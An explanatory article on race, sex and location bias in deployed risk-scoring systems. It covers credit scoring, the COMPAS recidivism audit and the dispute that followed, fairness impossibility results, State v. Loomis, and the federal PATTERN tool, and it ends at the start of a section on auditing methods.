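# Race, gender and location bias found in deployed machine-learning decision systems

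## How scoring systems reach decisions, and what counts as discrimination

Lenders, courts, police forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and employers use risk scores to help make many of their decisions about people. A risk score is a number that ranks each person by how likely an outcome is, such as a missed loan payment, a new arrest or a costly illness. Lenders used these scores long before machine learning, in which computers fit statistical models to past records, became common. Researchers, journalists and regulators have since found systems whose scores or errors differ by race, sex or neighbourhood. Such differences are usually called bias, but not every bias is discrimination in the legal sense.

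The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which covered recruitment, finance, policing and local government in Britain, treats the risk of biased decisions as well established. It calls the evidence "far less clear" on whether algorithms carry more of that risk than the earlier human decisions did.

### From application to decision

Suppose a woman named Ana asks a bank for a $10,000 car loan. The bank's work on the decision began years earlier. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's examination manual with text from March 2007, describes the usual procedure for credit cards. Car loans go through much the same stages.

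To build a credit model, the bank first gathers records of past applicants. A typical sample holds at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank refused. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and lending to them to find out would cost too much, so modelers guess their outcomes, a practice called reject inference.

The bank next chooses the target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. Its files don't record who is a "bad borrower", so someone at the bank has to define the term. Banks define it differently, but for customers with sound credit, a common threshold is 90 days behind on payments. Ana's bank counts a borrower as bad if a payment is 90 days late within two years of the loan.

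Then the bank chooses its inputs. It may start with hundreds of candidate facts, such as past repayment, present debts, time at the current address, time with the current employer and occupation, and keep the few that best separate good accounts from bad ones. It leaves out race, which the law forbids it to use. A statistical procedure then searches for the weighting of those inputs that best reproduces the outcomes already on file. This search is called "training", and the resulting formula is the model. The bank checks the model on records it kept out of training.

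When Ana applies for a loan, the bank's model gives her a score of 0.18, an estimated 18% chance that she will fall 90 days behind. To turn scores into decisions, the bank sets a threshold above which it refuses applicants. Suppose a loan that goes well earns the bank $1,000 and one that goes badly loses it $4,000. At risk *p*, the bank expects to gain 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and lose 4,000 × *p*, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.2. A bank that considers only its expected profit, and not the harm a mistaken refusal would do to Ana, therefore lends below 20% and refuses above it. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains in general form how the threshold changes with the costs.

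Some banks have staff review applicants who score near the threshold. If Ana's bank reviews everyone between 15% and 25%, a loan officer reads her file, sees that her one late payment dates from a hospital stay, and approves the loan. Staff can also override scores outside that range. The FDIC wants examiners to watch for overrides, since a high volume of them amounts to having no threshold.

### Learned models, points tables and fixed rules

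Ana's bank uses a model that learned its weights from past data, and if the model is large, nobody could work out her score by hand. A points table is simpler because it just adds up a set number of points for each answer. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now publishes one, with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999. For the age of a person's current address, SCHUFA gives no points in the first seven months, 63 at ten years and the full 94 at twenty. A person with no payment default on file gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled one gets 100.

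Under a fixed rule, a set consequence follows whenever a condition holds, with no adding up. SCHUFA has such a rule alongside its table. If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA reports the default to the company that asked and does not calculate a score.

In practice these categories overlap. According to the FDIC, lenders usually derive the points in a table statistically from past accounts, so a table can be a learned model written in whole numbers. A score can also be built without data about the outcome. *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes applies a threshold to a formula that nobody fitted to diabetes records. The index runs too high for tall people, so it is a biased risk score even though it involves no machine learning.

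A new scoring table can also change people's scores when nothing about them has changed. After SCHUFA's switch, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reviewed cases that advice centres had handled between March and May 2026 and found reports that scores had dropped, sometimes markedly, with no recognisable change in behaviour. These are complaints from people who sought advice, so they cannot show how common such drops were.

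### Counting the mistakes

To see how well a model works, its operator has to compare its predictions with outcomes. Suppose Ana's bank tests its model by scoring 100 applicants, lending to all of them regardless of score and waiting two years. The model flags 25 as likely to default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
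| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group in which the outcome occurs: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 10 of the 80 who repaid, or 12.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share the model missed among people with the outcome: 5 of the 20 who defaulted, or 25%.
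- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome: 15 of 25, or 60%.

The ten people who repaid but whom the model would have refused make up 12.5% of everyone who repaid and 40% of everyone the model would have refused. An operator defending the system can correctly quote the first figure from the table, and a critic can correctly quote the second.

A stricter threshold misses fewer defaulters but rejects more good borrowers. If the bank flags 40 applicants and catches 18 of the 20 defaulters, the false negative rate drops to 10%, but 22 good borrowers are also flagged and the false positive rate rises to 27.5%. "Positive" here means only that the model predicted the outcome it was built to detect. In lending that outcome is default, so a false positive is a reliable borrower who is refused. In hiring it is usually success in the job, so a good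 candidate who is rejected is a false negative. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion.

To look for bias, an auditor draws up one such table for each group and compares the rates. The result can depend on which rate the auditor compares. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, warns that some fairness measures conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them at once.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. In an FDIC example of poor calibration, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers at a given score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The percentages are wrong, but the score may still rank people in the right order.

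A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each sex. If 100 men and 100 women all have a score of 20%, and 25 of the men and 15 of the women default, the total is 40 in 200, as predicted, but the score understates the men's risk and overstates the women's. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, Ana's 18% would describe everyone who shares her score, not Ana individually.

Learned models are often calibrated for each group without any correction. *Classification* demonstrates this with a model that predicts income from census records in California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to the true rates for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration without correction requires that the model's inputs indicate, directly or indirectly, which group a person belongs to.

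### Why deleting race or sex does not delete the information

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Which traits are protected depends on the country and the field. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the same textbook, says that those protected in US credit decisions include race, sex, age, national origin, marital status and receipt of public assistance. None of the six federal statutes in that chapter's overview lists place of residence. A lender that treats two neighbourhoods differently therefore risks breaking those laws mainly when neighbourhood is correlated with race or another listed trait.

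A permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, is a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose twenty years of records contain nothing about skin colour, but whose model learns that people from one postal code tend to default. If most residents of that postal code are Black, the model gives Black applicants lower scores without any record of their skin colour. The ICO gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies, which may disproportionately select women where more women than men work part-time.

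Many operators defend their systems by saying that they removed race and sex from the data. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", and it fails when the remaining inputs together reveal race or sex, even if each reveals almost nothing alone. Suppose the average value of one input differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of men and women and bell-shaped distributions, a guess at someone's sex from that input is right about 54% of the time. Combining *n* independent inputs of the same strength widens the gap between the groups to 0.2√*n* standard deviations, and the guess is then right with probability Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 69% for 25 inputs, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. A model trained on those 400 inputs can produce nearly the same scores as one that was also given sex.

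Real inputs overlap, so the gain is smaller. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) took 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records, removed gender and trained a second model to guess it from the other fields. Its best AUC was 0.65, meaning that given a random woman and a random man, it could tell which was which 65% of the time, where chance gives 50%. It did better when age and marital status stayed in the data. They conclude that removing gender leaves structural bias in place, but their results show only that some information about gender survived. The models that predicted default gave men and women favourable results at almost equal rates, so being able to recover a trait from the data does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed.

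Many proxies are legitimately relevant to the decision, and the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, whom the 2025 paper quotes, argue that deleting them as well lowers accuracy for everybody. Deleting a trait is more likely to work with a short, hand-picked list of inputs, which may contain no good substitute for it. Even then, each input is worth checking. SCHUFA gives 63 points for ten years at one address, which a person who moved to Germany three years ago cannot yet earn, however reliably that person pays.

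### Where bias can enter

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two engineers with seemingly the same problem. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by adding pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. Adding more women's records doesn't help, because the model is trained to predict human assessors' ratings, and the ratings in the new records reflect the same prejudice. The remedy therefore depends on where the bias enters, and in a system like the one that scored Ana, it can enter at six points.

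The target may be a stand-in for what users want to know, as when police data record arrests and the model's users read them as crimes. The records may preserve old prejudice or contain few people from some group. The inputs may include proxies, or facts that the operator measures less well for some people than for others. Accuracy may differ between groups because a model fits the majority's patterns best. The ICO notes that a model trained mostly on men could predict low repayment for women even if the women in the data repaid more often. A threshold that is the same for everyone may still exclude far more of one group than another. People may also misuse the score, for instance by treating the machine's rejection as final, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as automation bias. The same list includes feedback, in which a model's decisions shape the records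 used to train later models.

### When a difference is unlawful

US law has two main doctrines of discrimination. Disparate treatment, closest to what European law calls direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A bank that added five points of risk to every woman's score would clearly be doing this. Disparate impact, roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination, means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. This second doctrine grew out of a case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect.

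A disparate-impact claim in employment has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that selection rates differ disproportionately between groups. The employer may then offer a business justification. If the justification succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have met the employer's aims with less discriminatory effect. A common measure for the first step is the selection ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. If a bank approves 75 of 100 applicants in one group and 95 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.79, just below the 0.8 often used as a warning threshold.

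Lawyers can disagree about which doctrine covers a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper with declared interests in the US lending company Upstart, takes the view that a model trained on ZIP codes, surnames or occupations can arguably amount to disparate treatment when those inputs carry the same information as race. The textbook chapter equates disparate treatment with intent, and on that reading a lender who never meant to sort by race would more naturally face a disparate-impact claim. The choice now matters for US lenders because, under a new federal credit rule, the credit act does not cover disparate impact. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), though NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a pending lawsuit to vacate it.

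A measured gap between groups is therefore grounds for a legal inquiry but does not settle it. The ICO describes a bank whose tests show that its model tends to give women lower credit scores. The regulator writes that this looks discriminatory but may still be lawful under British equality law if the bank can show that the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Equal selection rates do not rule out discrimination either. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups, giving a selection ratio of 1, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. A few years later, the carelessly chosen group has a worse performance record, which will be used to train the next model.

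## Criminal risk scores: unequal mistakes by race and sex

American judges, parole boards and probation officers often see a score that estimates a person's risk of being arrested again. The best known of these scores come from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared COMPAS scores from one Florida county with later arrests and concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The company that sells COMPAS used the same records to argue that they were not. The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which rate to compare, and the conflict between those rates affects almost every risk score.

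### What COMPAS is and how courts used it

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and designed COMPAS for jails, courts and prisons. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main article (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), describes a questionnaire of 137 items. Defendants answer some, and staff take the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take illegal drugs and whether a hungry person has a right to steal, but none is about race.

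Most of those items feed separate scales for "needs", such as substance abuse or social isolation, and do not affect the risk score. The needs scales are supposed to help staff choose a treatment programme. A 2018 article in the journal *Science Advances* treated all 137 items as inputs to the risk score. The company, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the score has six inputs. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing the company's guide for practitioners, describes the score for violent offences as a weighted sum of five variables, including age. COMPAS is therefore much closer to a points table than to a large learned model, but the company keeps the weights secret.

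Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. Both can act as proxies for race. Brennan acknowledged that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said.

Each score runs from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The numbers are ranks, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of arrest. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered the questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

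Other places used COMPAS after conviction. In Wisconsin, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Judge James Babler had seen that COMPAS rated the man a high risk for violence. He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison with three years of supervision. Wisconsin judges are not supposed to give longer sentences for higher scores.

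### How ProPublica tested it

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explain that they chose Broward County because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. They asked the sheriff's office for every COMPAS score from 2013 and 2014 and received scores for 18,610 people. After removing people scored at parole, probation or another stage, they had 11,757 defendants awaiting trial.

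To learn what those defendants did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to April 1, 2016. They matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong dates caused some false matches, and the reporters found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They used the sheriff's classification of each defendant's race.

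They tested the scores against new arrests within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide gives for its recidivism score. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes committed before the screening. Time behind bars did not count towards the two years. This left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

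COMPAS has three risk levels, but calculating false positive and false negative rates requires a single threshold. The reporters set it between low and medium, because Northpointe's guide says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. In the table below, "flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
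| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag white people far more often than Black people. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook from Elements of Data Science, reproduces these results from the public data file.

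A higher threshold does not remove the gap. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew. The score for violent offences had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and only 20% of the people it flagged had a new arrest for violence.

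Of the people the general COMPAS score flagged, 61% had a new arrest. The main article therefore called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", which understates its accuracy. Flagging defendants at random would give a rate of about 45%, the same as in the whole file. COMPAS does 16 points better, which is still a modest performance. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts COMPAS's ceiling at about 65% correct predictions, roughly what people with no expertise in criminal justice achieve.

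The reporters also used a regression to check whether criminal history could explain the racial difference. Among defendants with similar prior offences, age, sex, type of charge and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. Age mattered more than race, since people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to receive such a score.

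The article's opening story cannot isolate the effect of race on COMPAS scores, because age also affects the scores and the two people it compares were 23 years apart. COMPAS rated a Black 18-year-old high risk after she took a child's bicycle and scooter. It rated a white man of 41 low risk, although he had served prison time for armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft, so both predictions were wrong.

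### The defence: a score should mean the same for everyone

Northpointe looked at the people COMPAS had flagged and calculated how many had no new arrest, whereas ProPublica had calculated how many of the people with no new arrest had been flagged. On ProPublica's counts, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest, a small difference in favour of Black defendants.

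A risk score has predictive parity when its positive predictive value is the same for each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS meets this standard at every threshold from 4 upwards, and that its scores are approximately calibrated for both races. If a flag instead meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for the other, a judge who wanted to treat equal risks equally would have to consider the defendant's race when interpreting each score.

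In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the risk scores more broadly in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. One of them worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. They argued that educational and psychological testing has established standards for detecting bias, which check whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group. They applied those standards to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data.

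| COMPAS level | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The score also ranked people about equally well within each race. Its AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, where 0.5 is chance. Adding race to a regression that already included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions. Flores and colleagues concluded that Black defendants' higher average scores reflected their higher arrest rates and were not evidence of a biased test.

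They objected that ProPublica's regression behind the 45% figure uses a later arrest to explain a score, which reverses the normal order of prediction. They also objected that Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That may be true, but Broward County used the scales on defendants awaiting trial, so an audit of those defendants tested the system as the county ran it.

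Their objection to the threshold changes little. When they counted medium as well as high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the rates were 14% and 5%. Those figures are close to ProPublica's and show the same gap.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the company had compared the races without adjusting for age, sex and prior crimes. After adjustment, it argued, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. The original analysis had suggested something similar. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to have a new arrest as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Flores and colleagues thought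 it careless to base a conclusion on it in a sample of more than 10,000 people. The table above suggests that the ratio was lower for Black defendants largely because those rated low-risk had more new arrests than low-risk white defendants, which made the denominator larger.

### An error in the shared data

Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by screening date and found a mistake that both sides had overlooked. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The reporters had correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but had mistakenly kept them if they did.

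If the county screened two people in August 2014 and only one had a new arrest in 2015, only that person appears in the data. The file contained 998 such people. Removing them reduces it from 7,214 people to 6,216 and lowers the base rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
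| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

All 998 people had a new arrest, so they don't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without one. They barely affect the false negative rate, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of them, almost the same share as among the other people with new arrests.

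ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its data error. Most of Northpointe's also holds, since flagged Black defendants still have a slightly higher arrest rate than flagged white defendants. But the score looks worse overall. In the corrected file, 48% of all flagged defendants had no new arrest, compared with 39% before. Barenstein points out that Northpointe and Flores's team both used the faulty data, so the arrest rates they reported are too high as well.

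These figures describe scores and later arrests, so they do not show how many people stayed in jail because of a false positive. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much judges rely on the scores when setting bail, but cites a 2018 working paper by the economist Cowgill that used ProPublica's data and found that the scores had a non-trivial effect on decisions at the boundaries between risk levels.

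### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova showed that a single equation links the rates on which the two sides relied. It takes only a few steps to derive.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them will have a new arrest. The score misses a share FNR of those people and flags the rest, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and the number of false positives is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate, FPR, divides that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who have no new arrest:

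FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts necessarily satisfy the equation. For Black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which gives 0.235. These products match the false positive rates in ProPublica's table, apart from rounding.

A better-balanced COMPAS might have a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.37 for both races. The last two factors would then be the same for both, with a product of 0.403. With a base rate of *p* = 0.514, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.058 × 0.403, or about 43%. With *p* = 0.394, the rate for white defendants would be 0.650 × 0.403, or about 26%. Most of the gap would remain even though the two groups differed only in their base rates.

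A designer could close that gap, but only by opening another one:

- To give both races a false positive rate of 26% and keep the predictive value at 61%, the score would have to miss 61% of the Black defendants who have a new arrest, compared with 37% of the white ones.
- To give both races a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%, the designer would have to accept predictive values of about 68% for Black and 56% for white defendants. A flag would then mean a lower risk for a white defendant, and judges would have a reason to discount it.

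The equation accounts for only part of the gap that ProPublica found. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.6 times the rate for white defendants in the balanced version, but the ratio was 1.9 in the real COMPAS, largely because it missed so many more of the white defendants who had a new arrest. When predictive values are equal, different base rates make some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but they do not determine the size of each gap.

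Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance would affect defendants under a simple hypothetical policy that gives everyone flagged a long penalty and everyone else a short one. If the two penalties differ by ten months, Black defendants who are not rearrested would serve on average about 2.1 months more than white defendants who are not rearrested, which is ten months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. This gap arises even though the policy applies the same rule to everyone and the score satisfies predictive parity.

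### The same conflict without a threshold

It might seem that the problem comes from cutting a ten-point scale in two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: the scores match the actual rates in each group.
- Balance for people with the outcome: their average score is the same in both groups.
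- Balance for people without the outcome: their average score is the same in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of the people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who do not. The group's average is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and setting this equal to *p* gives

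*y* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*)

Suppose *x* is 0.6 in both groups. Then *y* must be 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 40%. The two values of *y* can match only if the base rates match or if *x* is 1, in which case *y* is 0 and the score makes no mistakes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. This holds however the score is produced, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict. The researchers did not recommend which condition to give up.

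### What the two sides conclude

Defenders of COMPAS argue that the theorems clear the tool. In their view, if Black defendants have more new arrests, any score that means the same thing for both races will produce more false positives among them, so the disparity follows from the math and isn't evidence of bias. Some defenders add that equal error rates would reduce public safety. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this argument about the common definitions of fairness in a passage that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote.

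Critics accept the arithmetic but argue that calibration does not help a person jailed because of a false positive, and that if such people are disproportionately Black, courts have reason to reconsider how they use the score. Critics also question the base rates, because ProPublica's data records arrests and charges, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk that a Black defendant will commit a crime. Neither theorem accounts for this problem, because both take the recorded outcome as given.

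Which error rate matters most depends on what follows from a flag, which the theorems do not address. When a flag leads to detention, the false positive rate matters more because the people wrongly flagged are the ones harmed. When it leads to drug treatment or help with housing, a flag may be a benefit, and the greater harm is then to the people the score misses. Chouldechova limits her analysis of penalties to uses in which high-risk people fare worse, and mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, used in federal probation, as a score intended to guide support.

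Studies of other tools have found similar racial differences. Larson and colleagues cite a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme whom staff had scored with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a competitor of COMPAS. The inventory wrongly classed 42.7% of African American men as high risk, against 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men. Larson and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Black offenders had higher average scores, but the researchers, including Lowenkamp, concluded that bias did not cause the difference.

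The dispute has mostly been about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to test the accuracy of COMPAS for Hispanic defendants and argued that risk tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities. The two-year file includes only 637 Hispanic defendants, so estimates for that group are less certain.

### New analyses of the old data

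Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, used the audit's records to test whether Black and white defendants at the same COMPAS level are rearrested at the same pace. They followed 8,690 people from their first release. At each point in time, they compared the number of arrests in each group with the number expected if race made no difference. They then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

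At the medium and high risk levels, new arrest rates did not differ significantly between Black and white defendants. At the low level, 492 of 2,179 Black defendants (23%) had a new arrest, compared with 409 of 2,362 white defendants (17%). The difference became statistically detectable after about nine months. It persisted among people with identical scores from 1 to 10, and when some people were deliberately moved between levels in a way that worked against the finding. After adjustment for other recorded characteristics, low-risk Black defendants had new arrests at 1.25 times the rate of low-risk white defendants.

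Black defendants with low COMPAS scores were arrested more often than their scores predicted, so the score was not simply too harsh on Black defendants. Han and colleagues suggest that poorer access to housing, jobs and support after release could explain the gap, and acknowledge that heavier policing could too. The data don't cover any of these factors. If policing is the cause, raising the scores of Black defendants rated low-risk would improve calibration but treat them less fairly.

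Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are more critical of COMPAS. Using methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they conclude that being Black itself raises a defendant's score, and that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their data. They also dispute that making predictions fairer must make them less accurate. When the recorded outcomes are biased, a fairness constraint that moves predictions away from those outcomes may bring them closer to actual violent crime.

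Their claim about amplification needs a qualification. They describe ProPublica's file as the "training dataset" of COMPAS, but ProPublica collected it from defendants whom COMPAS had already scored. Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to develop the score are not public. A comparison with ProPublica's file can therefore show how regression models behave when fitted to those records, but not how much bias Northpointe's formula added to the data the company used to develop it.

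The two new analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the result still depends on what each one holds constant. In a comparison similar to Northpointe's, Han and colleagues look at people with the same score and find more arrests among the Black defendants at the low level. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai examine how a defendant's race affects the score, much as ProPublica's regression did.

### Women's scores and State v. Loomis

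ProPublica's finding about sex received less attention than its finding about race, although it is in one respect stronger evidence against COMPAS. Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5% of women with a high-risk label had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by pointing out that a high score meant nearly the same thing for both racial groups, but COMPAS failed the same test for sex. A judge who took the label at face value would overestimate the danger a woman posed. In the regression, women were also 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score.

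Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. Chouldechova reports early findings that another tool, the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment, was calibrated by race but not by sex.

Adding sex as an input to the model, or building separate scales for men and women, would reduce the miscalibration by bringing predictions closer to actual arrest rates. But two people with identical records could then receive different scores because one is a man, which can look like disparate treatment.

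The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the formula was secret, relied on data about groups and took his sex into account.

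The court rejected the challenge. On sex, it reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that accounted for this would be more accurate. It said that using sex for this reason served defendants as well as the courts and had no discriminatory purpose. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Loomis had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, so the ruling did not decide whether using sex in this way is unlawful discrimination.

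The court did bar judges from using COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from making the score the deciding factor in a sentence. Presentence reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

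### PATTERN, a federal score with mandatory reviews

Public agencies often adopted COMPAS before testing it. New York State began a pilot in 2001 and extended the tool to probation departments outside New York City by 2010, but did not publish a comprehensive evaluation until 2012. That evaluation covered more than 16,000 people on probation but did not examine racial differences.

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress required a risk assessment for federal prisoners and annual public reviews of it. The result was PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It is a points table with separate scales for men and women, and its developers derived the weights statistically from past cases. Prisoners in the two lowest risk categories can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier, so a mistaken high score can keep someone in prison longer.

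PATTERN ranks people by risk somewhat better than COMPAS did in Broward County. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for version 1.3, while Flores's team found 0.71 for COMPAS. The comparison is rough because the two tools score different populations. AUC is also a poor guide to racial fairness, because a score can rank people well within each group and still overstate the risk of one group as a whole.

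The reviews therefore examine what the law calls racial and ethnic neutrality. They include tests for differential prediction, which check whether people of different races with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Flores's team had defended this standard. In its 2021 review, the department found that the score for general recidivism overpredicted the risk of many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. The score for violent recidivism underpredicted the risk for some groups, so predictions for Black prisoners could err in opposite directions for the two outcomes.

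The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth in its series, added information on individual items by race and ethnic group, which can help locate the questions that produce a gap between groups. A journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), also tested the tool's predictive strength and its neutrality by race. The article was not a fully independent check, because the institute had hired Labrecque and Hester as consultants for its official reviews.

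## How auditors find bias in a working system

What an audit can prove depends largely on the auditor's access to the system and its records. The official reviewers of PATTERN work from the government's own records, and a bank regulator can demand a lender's files. Most people who want to test a scoring system have far less access. A reporter may have only public records, and an outside researcher may only be able to submit applications and see the results.

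### Public records and the selection ratio

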